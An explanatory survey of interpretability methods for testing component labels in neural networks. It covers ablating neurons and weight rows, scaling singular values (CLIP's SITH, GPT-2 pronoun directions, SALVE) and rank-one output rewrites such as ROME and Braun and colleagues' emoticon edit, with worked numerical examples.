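A label may describe only part of what a neuron does, so deleting the whole neuron tests the label poorly. Avrahamy and colleagues instead remove one direction v from the neuron's weights and leave the rest. To find these directions, they rotate the weight vector until its scores over the vocabulary concentrate on a few tokens. They call each resulting direction a vocabulary channel. They studied 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

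One test of a neuron's input weights used the 1,000 examples that activated the neuron most, each matched to the channel it overlapped with most. Projecting a channel out of the weights drove the neuron's activation towards zero on the examples matched to that channel, but left it close to its original level on examples matched to other channels.

Part of this result follows from the test's design. If v has length one, removing it lowers the neuron's input signal by (w·v)(v·x), and the matching procedure selects inputs x with large v·x. The other examples hardly changed, which is more informative because it means the neuron responds to them through other directions.

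For the output weights, Avrahamy and colleagues inserted the neuron's weight vector into a prompt that leads the model to put the vector into words, and counted how often a channel's top 50 tokens appeared. Removing the channel cut their frequency by 87–90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised it by 14–24% on average, but the effect varied widely between channels, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points. Because the test decodes stored weights and doesn't measure the model's answers to ordinary prompts, it is good evidence about what a neuron writes but can't show that any behaviour depends on the neuron.

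### Zeroing the rows that a score calls unimportant

Many methods give each part of a network an even simpler label, a score for how important it is. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested seven of these methods on five language models in *Faithfulness to Refusal* by zeroing rows of weight matrices. Each row produces one of the layer's output numbers. They ranked all the rows in a model's attention and MLP layers together, zeroed the lowest-ranked share, and measured the model's perplexity. In a separate run, they zeroed the highest-ranked share. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a value of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

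If a score ranks rows well, removing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm and removing the highest-ranked rows should do a lot of harm. Eswar and colleagues also measured stability by comparing each method's ranking from 8 text samples with its ranking from 128. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 before editing.

| Scoring method | Stability (rank correlation) | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% | Perplexity without the highest-ranked 30% |
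| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wanda: weight size times typical input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation: average size of the row's output | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Integrated gradients: gradients summed along a path from zero | 0.965 | 98 | 1.4 million |
| Average of the integrated-gradients and relevance rankings | 0.945 | 66 | 1.5 million |
| Relevance propagation: the output score traced back through the layers | 0.913 | 830 | 8.3 million |
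| Random | | 762,286 | 645,432 |

Wanda's ranking was the most stable but the least faithful of the five that use data. Its order barely changes with the sample, but removing the rows it ranks as least important badly damages the model. Extra data made this worse, raising perplexity after removal from 197,000 with 8 samples to 360,000 with 128. Eswar and colleagues emphasise mean activation, which has the same problem in a milder form. A score that used only the size of the weights would be perfectly stable, because the weights don't depend on the sample. So getting the same label every time shows that the procedure is repeatable, but the label may still be wrong.

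However, the ranking of methods depends on the model and on how much the edit removes. On Gemma-3-12B, removing the lowest-ranked 10% by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while removing the lowest-ranked 10% by integrated gradients raised it to 57. At 30%, the order reversed.

The very large perplexities also warrant caution. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a model with a perplexity above that predicts worse than one that gives every token the same probability. Eswar and colleagues argue that subtracting one perplexity from the other cancels the general damage from removing so many rows. If it did, random rankings would give differences near zero, but they gave about −117,000 on Llama-3.1-8B and −3 billion on Gemma-3-12B. Comparisons between two badly damaged models therefore aren't strong evidence, although the contrast between a perplexity of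 66 or 98 and one above 100,000 is.

As a control, Eswar and colleagues kept the number of rows that each method removed from each layer, but picked the rows within the layer at random. For integrated gradients, perplexity rose from 98 to 1,301, so its choice of rows matters. For relevance propagation, random rows did better than its own choice, with a perplexity of 459 instead of 830, so its advantage over the simpler scores in the table could come entirely from picking the right layers. Because a 30% removal deletes about 413,000 rows at once, even a good result shows only that the ranking is useful on average, and barely tests the label on any single row.

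### When removing a component changes nothing

Removal can also fail to reveal a component's real role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in a preliminary check that removing a single autoencoder feature from Gemma 3 rarely changed a behaviour they already knew was tied to it. They give two reasons. Several features may each carry part of the same information, so the others remain after one is removed. The model may also read the information at more than one token, so it can recover at one position what the edit removed at another. They used steering instead, because adding a signal works even when the information is also carried elsewhere, though they acknowledge that steering pushes the model outside its usual range.

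Later layers can also compensate for the removed component. Researchers first saw this in detail in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to choose the correct one of two names. When they removed the attention heads that supply the name, backup heads took over, and heads that normally suppress the name did so less strongly. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. They called it the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

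*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews this history and some later explanations. One, from Rushing and Nanda, involves normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer reads it. If a removal makes the stream's vector shorter, normalisation scales up whatever remains, including any other support for the same answer. Another possibility is that other parts of the model were already pushing against the answer before the removal. The paper cites a study of 18 models in which the total push against the predicted token was a median of seven times the push for it. With opposing pushes this large, removing one component can easily weaken the opposition to the answer.

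*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked compensation in Pythia-410M by removing ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time. As the remaining retrieval heads contributed less, backup heads responded more. The heads that normally suppress copied tokens had less and less effect, and almost none by the tenth removal. The backup response did not appear when the study cut only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads. Compensation therefore depends on how the researcher makes the cut, and a test of one connection can miss it.

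A network may compensate for a removed component because it has lost particular information, or because any disturbance of the same size would trigger the same response. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in a vision model by comparing real removals with fake ones that had the same size and position but no relation to what the removed block computed. Compensation depended on the block's content, which supports the view that, at least in this model, other parts carry related information.

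### Removing components together

A null result doesn't by itself refute a label, because another component may do the same job. Suppose components A and B can each supply a German word ending, and the model gets the ending right 90% of the time with at least one of them and 10% of the time with neither. Removing only A or only B leaves accuracy at 90%, so only removing both shows that either matters. In a real example of such redundancy, Eswar and colleagues found that zeroing largely different sets of rows could make the same model refuse harmful requests.

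The number of tests grows quickly if every pair of components is tested. The 205 components that matter at a typical token in Braun and colleagues' model form 20,910 pairs, and a behaviour may have more than one backup. It takes fewer tests to remove the main components first and then measure the effect of removing each of the others, an approach that *Every Ablation Is a Dose* credits to Gong and colleagues. Components that matter much more after the first removal than before it are probably backups. For a single labelled component, this takes 204 further tests instead of 20,910.

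The matched controls for a joint removal are sets with the same number of components, of the same size and activity, that exclude the suspected backups. Even with these controls, a drop in German performance supports a label only for the group. A's own contribution is the extra harm from removing it after B, which in the example is the fall from 90% to 10%.

Removing components jointly can also hide effects. If two components push the output in opposite directions, removing both may leave it unchanged, even though removing either one would change it. Researchers should therefore remove the components both individually and together. If neither kind of removal harms the labelled behaviour more than the matched controls do, and the test can detect components known to matter, the null result is evidence against the label.

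## Testing a label by scaling singular values

Deleting a component allows only one comparison, between the model with it and the model without it. By scaling a singular value, a researcher can weaken a direction by a tenth, by half or entirely, or strengthen it, and compare the model's behavior at each setting. A prediction based on the label then has to match how the behavior changes across all the settings, which is less likely to happen by luck than correctly predicting a single drop.

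### The edit

Multiplying the i-th singular value by s adds (s − 1)σᵢwᵢrᵢᵀ to the matrix, so the output for an input x changes by (s − 1)σᵢ(rᵢ·x)wᵢ.

The matrix W with rows (6, 8) and (4, −3) has singular values 10 and 5. The first piece has read direction (0.6, 0.8) and write direction (1, 0), and the second has read direction (0.8, −0.6) and write direction (0, 1). Halving the first singular value means s = 0.5, so the edit adds −5 times the outer product of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The first row becomes (3, 4) and the second row stays the same.

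| Factor s on the first singular value | Output for input (2, 1) | Output for input (4, −3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | (−20, 5) | (0, 25) |
| 0 | (0, 5) | (0, 25) |
| 0.5 | (10, 5) | (0, 25) |
| 1 (no edit) | (20, 5) | (0, 25) |
| 1.5 | (30, 5) | (0, 25) |

The input (4, −3) has no overlap with the first read direction, so changing s does not affect its output. For the input (2, 1), changing s affects only the first output number, because the two write directions are at right angles.

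The size of the edit is |s − 1|σᵢ, so halving a singular value of 10 is as large an edit as deleting a singular value of 5. A matched control has to have the same |s − 1|σᵢ as well as the same s.

Directions with small singular values can carry learned information, so they are worth testing along with the largest ones. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the singular values of trained transformers with those of a random matrix and finds clear departures at both ends of the range. Multiplying a small singular value by an ordinary factor barely changes the weight matrix, so a null result for a small direction is only weak evidence against its label.

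### What a graded test adds

The matrix's output changes in proportion to s − 1 by arithmetic, whatever the label. The evidence has to come from the model's behaviour after the later layers have processed that output. Let B(s) be some measure of behaviour, such as the probability that the model continues an ambiguous prompt in German. For small edits,

B(s) ≈ B(1) + (s − 1)g

where g is the slope of the curve at s = 1. The effect doubles when the dose doubles and changes sign when the researcher strengthens the direction instead of weakening it.

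A reversal occurs for any direction with a nonzero slope, including a randomly chosen one, so a reversal alone is weak support for a label. Testing the label requires using it to predict which behaviour will change, in which direction, and by how much more than under matched controls. A random direction would have the predicted sign about half the time, so the correct sign alone can at most roughly double the odds that the label is right.

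The reversal is more useful for ruling out general damage. Training brings a model's average prediction error close to a minimum, where the slope is near zero, so a large enough edit tends to raise the error whether it strengthens or weakens a direction. Both edits to a "German" direction may therefore make the model worse at predicting German, and a researcher who measures only that will see a curve like that of any damaging edit. The model's tendency to switch into German is a better measure. If the label is correct, this tendency should rise when the direction gets stronger and fall when it gets weaker, and there is no reason to expect general damage to produce that pattern.

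### The first edits of singular directions

Beren Millidge and Sid Black popularised the idea in a 2022 post about GPT-2. They decomposed the attention heads' value-output matrices and the MLP matrices, then listed the tokens that each singular direction promotes. Many lists had an obvious theme. One head near the end of GPT-2 medium had separate directions for fire and ice.

Millidge and Black set a direction's singular value to zero. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the fire direction lowered the word's probability much more than removing other directions of the same head did, while removing the ice direction raised it. The design is good because the other directions act as controls and the two labels imply opposite effects. But the test covered very few cases, and they found that removing a direction in one place was rarely enough to change the model's overall behaviour.

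*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* later made the measurements more systematic. It estimates how much each singular direction in GPT-2's MLP layers contributes directly to a prediction, and is orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a second network.

### Editing CLIP by label

In March 2026, Gentile and colleagues combined labelling and editing in an automated method called SITH. They applied it to the last four layers of CLIP's image encoder, which have 16 heads each, and got 4,096 directions.

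To label a write direction, SITH searches a dictionary of 1.35 million concepts for the one whose text embedding is closest to it. It then looks for another concept that matches what the first leaves unexplained, and repeats this until it has five. From the second concept on, the search gives a bonus to concepts similar to those already chosen. For one direction, the five concepts are "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which a reader might shorten to "pairs".

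The bonus makes labels easier to read, but some of their coherence then comes from the labelling method, so a coherent label is weak evidence of a coherent direction. Without the bonus, the search reconstructed the directions well but often chose unrelated concepts, even when limited to five.

For the first two tests below, the language model GPT-5-mini rated each label from 1 to 5 for how closely it related to the concept the researchers wanted to remove.

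In the bird experiment mentioned earlier, which used the Waterbirds dataset, Gentile and colleagues zeroed every direction that scored at least 3 for "background" or "location". Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

| Edit | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Same number of random directions, average of 5 runs | 72.0 | 45.1 |
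| Whole heads with background labels | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Directions with background labels | 82.7 | 70.6 |

This is the strongest of the three results. Random edits lowered worst-group accuracy by 2.8 points and the labelled edit raised it by 22.7, so general damage can't explain the gain. However, removing whole heads raised it by 20.1 points. The result is therefore mostly evidence that certain heads carry information about scenery, and much less about particular directions within them. A better control for the direction labels would zero other directions with similar singular values in the same heads.

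Better bird classification also doesn't show that the edit removed information about the background from the model. The edit leaves the first 20 layers and all the MLP layers unchanged, and any of them may still carry that information. A direct test would be to ask the edited model to name the background. If the labels are right and the removal is thorough, it should do much worse at this than the original model.

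**Unsafe images and captions.** The second test used paired safe and unsafe images and captions. The model should retrieve the safe item that matches a query, even if the query is unsafe. The table shows how often that item was among the top ten results.

| Query | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe caption | 75.1 | 74.5 |
| Safe image | 77.0 | 77.3 |
| Unsafe caption | 29.3 | 29.5 |
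| Unsafe image | 38.9 | 40.4 |

Gentile and colleagues describe this as an improvement, particularly for unsafe queries, but the gains on those queries are only 0.2 and 1.5 points. Safe-CLIP, which was trained for this purpose from a different starting model, scores 46.3% and 62.3% on the same queries. The experiment has no random control, so even the 1.5-point gain may be unrelated to the labels. The small effect doesn't refute the labels either, because earlier layers may carry the same content and the edit doesn't change CLIP's text encoder.

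The sizes of the edits make this result even harder to interpret. Directions that scored 4 or 5 for unsafe content had their singular values set to zero, while directions that scored only 3 had theirs set to −1, which reverses what they write. So for two directions with the same original singular value, the one with the weaker label received the larger edit. Using a fixed value of −1 also makes the factor s depend on the original singular value. It is −0.25 for a singular value of 4 and −2 for a singular value of 0.5.

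**Ordinary classification.** The third test is the only one that scales by degrees. Gentile and colleagues gave each direction a relevance score R, based on the similarity between its label and concepts related to the names of the classes. They then multiplied its singular value by

s = max(0.8, R + τ)

where τ is a constant that determines how many directions end up above 1. Relevant directions became stronger, and irrelevant ones lost at most a fifth of their strength.

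| Dataset | No edit (%) | Random factors (%) | Factors from labels (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Textures | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

Accuracy rose in all three cases, as predicted, and random factors lowered it each time. But the gains are between 0.3 and 1.0 points, and the comparison doesn't include the spread of results for the random factors, so the aircraft result in particular could be due to chance. A stronger test would be to reverse the scaling, weakening the directions labeled relevant to flowers and strengthening those labeled irrelevant. If the labels identify what matters for flowers, this should reduce accuracy by more than random factors do.

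All three edits change many directions at once, so they test the labels only as a group. If an edit removes 200 directions with background labels and 20 of them produce the whole gain, the other 180 labels could be wrong without changing the result. Removing random halves of the labelled set would help detect this. If most of the labels are right, each half should produce a similar share of the gain, but if only a few directions produce it, the halves should differ widely. Testing a particular label still requires scaling its direction alone.

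### "He" and "she" in GPT-2

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) came closer to testing individual labels. The researchers examined the singular directions of GPT-2 small's attention heads using prompts such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't", where the next word should be "he".

Two of these directions promote feminine words. The one in head 9 of layer 10 promotes "her", "she" and "herself", and the one in head 7 of layer 11 promotes "herself", "Her" and "hers". A label based on these tokens would be "feminine pronouns" for both directions, but they respond to the prompt very differently.

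| | Layer 10 direction | Layer 11 direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular value | 9.15 | 22.07 |
| Average overlap with the read direction, "he" prompts | −0.273 | 0.755 |
| Average overlap with the read direction, "she" prompts | 0.652 | 0.774 |

Multiplying the difference in overlap by the singular value gives the difference in what each direction writes, which is about 8.5 for the layer 10 direction and 0.4 for the layer 11 direction. The layer 11 direction pushes towards feminine words almost equally in both contexts, so it can hardly help the model tell David from Mary.

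Doubling the singular value of the layer 10 direction should make "she" more likely after Mary and less likely after David, because the direction has a negative overlap on "he" prompts and so writes the opposite of its label there. Doubling the singular value of the layer 11 direction should make "she" more likely after both names. A researcher who tested only prompts about women would see "she" become more likely with either edit and might conclude that both directions track gender.

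Ahmad and colleagues also trained a factor between 0 and 1 for every direction, pushing the factors towards zero while keeping the model's predictions as close as possible to the original. They could remove about 97% of the directions, and accuracy on the pronoun task fell only from 77% to 75%. The layer 11 direction received a factor of nearly zero. Deleting it could still be harmful, because the training replaced the missing part with the direction's value on a contrasting prompt. A direction that takes the same value on both prompts gets a low factor even if it has a large effect on the output.

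They then tested the gender directions that had kept high factors. On each prompt, they replaced a direction's overlap a with its average a′ on prompts of the other gender, and added c(a′ − a)σw to the final residual stream, where c sets the strength. No single scaling of the weights can reproduce this activation edit. For one masculine direction, the average overlap is 0.115 on "he" prompts and −0.453 on "she" prompts, so the swap is like multiplying the singular value by −3.9 on a typical "he" prompt and by −0.25 on a typical "she" prompt.

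The table shows the correct pronoun's lead, which is its score minus the other pronoun's score. The flip rate is the share of originally correct predictions that switched to the other pronoun.

| Strength c | Lead on "he" prompts | Flipped to "she" | Lead on "she" prompts | Flipped to "he" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 2.53 | | 2.84 | |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
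| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

The effect grows steadily with the strength of the edit, as expected if the labels are correct. But only a normalisation step and the unembedding follow the edit, which is made after the last layer, so the effect would grow almost linearly whether or not the labels were correct. The results at strength 1 are more informative because the directions take the swapped values on real prompts.

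At that strength, the flip rates of 83.5% and 4.7% may overstate how much more the directions matter for "he" than for "she". Between strengths 1 and 2, the lead falls by almost the same amount on both kinds of prompt, 2.72 and 2.74. Extending these trends back to zero strength gives leads of 1.62 and 3.75. These should match the unedited leads of 2.53 and 2.84, but both differ by about 0.9 in favour of "she". The same gap appears when only the masculine or only the feminine directions are swapped.

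Something other than the swap therefore probably adds a constant push towards "she", perhaps a difference in how the edited and unedited scores were calculated. Without this push, a swap at strength 1 would bring the lead close to zero on both kinds of prompt. The swap would have reversed the lead completely if the directions carried all of the model's information about gender, so a lead near zero suggests that they carry about half of it. Running the edited code at zero strength would have revealed the constant push, and any graded test should include such a run.

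### A dose curve with a cliff

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, made graded edits to image classifiers. SALVE doesn't scale singular values. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the activations just before the classifier's final layer, picks a feature, and multiplies each final-layer weight by

max(0, 1 ± α|cⱼ|)

Here cⱼ is the size of the feature in activation coordinate j, and α is the dose. A plus sign strengthens the feature and a minus sign weakens it. The edit is less selective than singular-value scaling because it changes the weights on every coordinate the feature uses. It can therefore affect an activation that has no overlap with the feature as a whole.

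The main tests used ResNet-18, a standard image network, on ten classes of photos. Weakening the main "church" feature had almost no effect on accuracy for churches until α passed a threshold, and then accuracy fell steeply to near zero. Other classes were largely unaffected.

Accuracy can fall steeply even when the feature's effect weakens gradually. For moderate doses α, the church score falls in a straight line, z − αR, where z is the original score and R measures how much of that score depends on the coordinates the feature uses. Suppose z is 12, R is 4, and the next-best class stays at 6. The church score is 10 at α = 0.5 and 8 at α = 1, but the prediction stays "church" until α passes 1.5. Because accuracy doesn't show this gradual decline, a graded test should also record scores or probabilities.

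Suppressing a class is also weak evidence for a feature's label. Flovik got a similar result with a rank-one edit based on a single image of the class, without using any feature. Ten autoencoders trained from different starting points learned different sets of features but gave nearly identical suppression curves. The curves seem to depend mostly on how the network represents the class, and many edits aimed at that class will produce them.

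A feature labelled "tower" gives better evidence because Flovik changed it in both directions. The feature activates on churches and on old petrol pumps shaped like columns. Weakening it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, and strengthening it raised accuracy. Weakening it had little effect on churches, presumably because the network can also recognise them by other features. Accuracy on chain saws changed slightly in the opposite direction, rising when the feature was weakened and falling when it was strengthened. The label "tower" gives no reason to expect this, which shows that off-target effects can reverse as cleanly as on-target ones when the edit is reversed.

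In a few versions of ResNet-18, accuracy on a class fell at first and then partly recovered at higher doses. Every class could be suppressed almost completely in networks trained with batches of 8 to 16 images, but only some classes could in networks trained with batches of 64 to 128. An irregular curve of accuracy against dose may therefore reflect how the network mixes its features, and doesn't by itself refute a label.

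### When the axis is arbitrary

Singular directions must be at right angles to each other even where the network's concepts are not, and no choice of scaling factor can correct this.

Suppose a head detects German and Dutch along two perpendicular read directions. It writes the unit vector g for German and the unit vector d for Dutch, and their dot product is 0.6 because the languages have much in common. The singular value decomposition contains neither g nor d. Its first write direction points along g + d, with a singular value of 1.26, and its second points along g − d, with a singular value of 0.63. Reasonable labels would be "German or Dutch" and "German rather than Dutch". Scaling either singular value cannot remove German alone. For example, deleting the first component changes the head's output for German text from g to (g − d)/2, which is half the German signal minus half the Dutch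 signal.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match the model's real subroutines. Singular directions must be at right angles to each other, a constraint that learned components avoid. Learned components can be scaled in the same way, as Braun and colleagues do with a German subcomponent.

Equal singular values cause a different problem, because the decomposition is then no longer unique. In the two-by-two example, halving the first singular value left a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (4, −3), whose singular values are both 5. The original read directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), still give a valid decomposition, but so does any other pair of perpendicular unit vectors, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose write directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). A researcher who recomputed the decomposition after the edit could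 therefore get different directions to label, even though both sets describe the same edited matrix.

Nearly equal singular values are almost as bad as equal ones, because a small change to the matrix can rotate the singular directions a lot. In a matrix with 5.05 and 4.95 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, changing the two zeros to 0.05 rotates the singular directions by 22.5 degrees, though the change is only about 1% of the size of the singular values. If the diagonal entries were 10 and 5, the same change would rotate the directions by about half a degree.

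Some evidence suggests that this problem is limited in CLIP. Gentile and colleagues trained the model further on photos of flowers, pets and birds, and the write directions hardly moved. If most of the directions had nearly equal singular values, even small weight changes should have mixed them. But the similarity measure emphasizes directions with large singular values, so it could miss mixing among the weaker ones.

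The directions also depend on which matrix the researcher decomposes. Gentile and colleagues first fold in the rescaling that CLIP applies before each attention layer. Ahmad and colleagues fold in the head's constant bias, which raises the number of directions from 64 to 65. Both choices are reasonable, but each can change the directions that receive labels.

A simple check is to add a little noise to the matrix, recompute the decomposition, and see whether the label still fits. If several directions with similar singular values mix, the researcher can label and scale them as a group. When the singular values are exactly equal, scaling them all by the same factor gives the same edited matrix regardless of which axes the calculation returns.

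## Testing a label by rewriting a component's output

A researcher can test a label by keeping the component's read direction and replacing its write direction. The component still responds to the same inputs but produces a different output, whereas removing or scaling it changes only how much it writes. If the label is right about when the component is active, the new behaviour should appear on the inputs the label describes and nowhere else.

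A rewrite lets the researcher choose the component's new output, and a redirected answer is better evidence for a label than a suppressed one, as in Birardi and Paulo's experiments. But the rewrite also discards the original output, so it provides little evidence of whether the label described that output correctly.

### The smallest edit that changes one output

Suppose a matrix W turns the input k into Wk, and the researcher wants it to produce v* instead. The change ΔW then has to satisfy ΔW k = v* − Wk. Many matrices do, and the one with the smallest sum of squared entries is

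ΔW = (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying this matrix by k cancels the kᵀk and leaves v* − Wk, as required. No smaller matrix works, because the output for k depends only on the part of each row that lies along k, and the rows of this matrix lie entirely along k. The edit has rank one, reading along k and writing along v* − Wk.

For any other input x, the output changes by

((k·x) / (k·k)) (v* − Wk)

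In general, the spillover to any input is the same change multiplied by that input's overlap with k. An input at right angles to k is unaffected, and an input with a negative overlap receives the opposite change.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, with k = (1, 0) and v* = (0, 1). The edit adds (−1, 1) to the output for k, and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), as intended. But the input (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap of 0.6 with k, so the edit adds 0.6 times (−1, 1) to its output, changing it from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). If (1, 0) stood for German and (0.6, 0.8) for Dutch, this formula could not change the German output without also changing the Dutch output, whatever the choice of v*.

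The rule describes only the edited matrix's output. A shift of 0.6 may have no effect on later layers, or it may be enough to change the model's answer.

### Weighting the edit by typical inputs

An editor who knows which inputs are common can choose a different read direction and avoid most of the spillover on them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) did this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treated the matrix as a memory that maps a set of inputs K to outputs V with the least squared error, and looked for the matrix that minimizes that error while also mapping k to v*.

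Let C = KKᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of input coordinates occurs together. The original matrix satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Adding the new requirement with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ for the edited matrix W′. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves ΔW C = Λkᵀ, so ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Choosing Λ so that k produces v* gives

ΔW = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Of all edits that map k to v*, this one causes the smallest total squared change in output over the sample K. If all input directions are equally common and uncorrelated, C is a multiple of the identity and the formula reduces to the simpler one. The share of the edit that an input x receives is now (kᵀC⁻¹x) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

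Suppose the sample in the example contains only the inputs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The weighted edit then reads along (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8).

| Input | Original output | After the simple edit | After the weighted edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |

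The weighted edit leaves (0.6, 0.8) alone but spills over to (0, 1), an input that the simple edit did not affect and the sample did not contain. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text, so their edits may show no spillover on similar text but still affect other inputs, such as computer code.

The weighting replaces k with a read direction built to be selective, so a selective result is partly due to C. To test how selective a labelled component is, the researcher has to keep the component's own read direction.

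### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

Braun and colleagues rewrote the output of one subcomponent of their small language model by hand and kept the part that detects its input. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face by predicting "o" after the opening colon. A rule tied to the colon would not work, because colons also appear in ordinary text, so the edit had to use the model's own way of recognising the start of an emoticon.

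They found six subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon and barely active on the same character elsewhere. All six are in the output matrix of the third of the model's four MLP layers. The one they chose is labeled "punctuation marks starting an emoticon". This label describes only when the subcomponent is active, which is the part of a label that a rewrite can test. Most of the other labels also mention an output, as in "predicts emoticons and smiley faces".

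Let r be the subcomponent's read direction, w its write direction, and û a vector of length one along the unembedding direction for "o". The edited matrix is

W′ = W − (w + αû)rᵀ

This replaces the old piece, wrᵀ, with −αûrᵀ. The minus sign is needed because r·x is negative at the start of an emoticon, so a plus sign would make "o" less likely. If α is 3 and r·x is −2, the new piece adds 6û to the residual stream and raises the score of "o".

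The on-target measure was the average probability of "o" on tokens where the subcomponent is active. For off-target effects, Braun and colleagues used two versions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and edited models' predictions. The surrounding divergence covers the 20 tokens before and the 20 after each token where the subcomponent is causally important. The global divergence covers tokens from the whole dataset, except those where the subcomponent is causally important.

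The two measures can detect different problems. The last attention layer can carry the new "o" signal from an emoticon to later tokens, which would raise the surrounding divergence. Weak responses to unrelated text would raise the global divergence. By the spillover rule, the edit changes the matrix's output by −(r·x)(w + αû) on every token, so a larger α makes "o" more likely after emoticons but also increases the disturbance wherever r·x is not quite zero.

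For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix. A LoRA adapter is a small low-rank matrix added to an existing weight matrix. They trained each adapter to predict "o" at the right place and penalised changes to predictions on the surrounding tokens.

| Adapter | Surrounding divergence | Global divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on 10 examples | Better than the hand edit | Not better than the hand edit |
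| Trained on 947 examples | Better than the hand edit | Better than the hand edit |

"Better" here means a better trade-off between predicting "o" and leaving other predictions unchanged. The adapters trained on 10 examples did well on the kind of text they had trained on, but not on the rest of the dataset. Those trained on 947 examples beat the hand edit everywhere.

Braun and colleagues call the example "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that deal only with emoticons. However, this was the first editing technique they tried, and they think a better write direction could avoid disturbing the next layer.

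### What the emoticon edit confirms

The edit shows that this subcomponent responds strongly enough at the start of emoticons for its new output to change the model's prediction. A subcomponent that was only slightly active there would have needed a very large α, which would have caused a lot of spillover. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a later post from Goodfire, describes targeted and predictable editing as "some evidence" that the components capture real structure in the model. That description seems about right for the emoticon edit.

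The measurements are less informative about the label, because they use the subcomponent's own activity to decide which tokens count as on-target. Suppose the subcomponent also responded to the colon in "12:30". The edited model might then predict "o" after "12:", and this would count as a success. This prediction would not raise the global divergence either, since that measure leaves out tokens where the subcomponent is causally important. A stricter test would use a list of emoticons and ordinary colons compiled without looking at the subcomponent. The edited model should predict "o" after the emoticons but not after the ordinary colons.

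The edit also doesn't show whether this subcomponent matters more than the other five. Any component active on the same tokens could push the model towards "o" if a researcher gave it that write direction. Researchers could test the location claim by applying the same rewrite to each of the five and to matched controls without an emoticon label. Because the edit discards w, it also can't show what the subcomponent contributed to emoticons before the edit.

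The adapters' better scores do not count against the label, because training can adjust both what an adapter reads and what it writes, while the hand edit used a fixed read direction and a guessed write direction. Either difference could explain the gap. Braun and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which training may use only the read or write directions of chosen subcomponents. If training only the write direction closed the gap, the read direction would be as selective as the label implies, and the gap would have come from the poor guess at the write direction.

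### Does a successful fact edit show where the fact was?

ROME also began as a test of a label. To trace how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject's name and then restored parts of the model's internal state one at a time. The results pointed to the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name. The researchers proposed that these layers store facts about a subject and recall them at that token, and they tested this by writing false facts into one layer.

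To make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME first computes k, the input that represents the tower, by averaging the input to the MLP's output matrix at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" over 50 short random pieces of preceding text. Then it searches for v*, the output at that token that makes the model most likely to answer "Rome". A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones. Finally, the weighted rank-one edit makes the matrix produce v* for k.

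Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements, to test the method. The table shows results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The last column covers similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris, for which the old answer is true and should not change.

| Editing method | New answer more likely than old (%) | Same, on paraphrases (%) | Old answer still more likely for similar subjects (%) |
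| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Similar subjects are a much harder test than unrelated ones, as the spillover rule would suggest. On another benchmark, which checks unrelated facts, fine-tuning lowered accuracy only from 24.2% to 23.2%.

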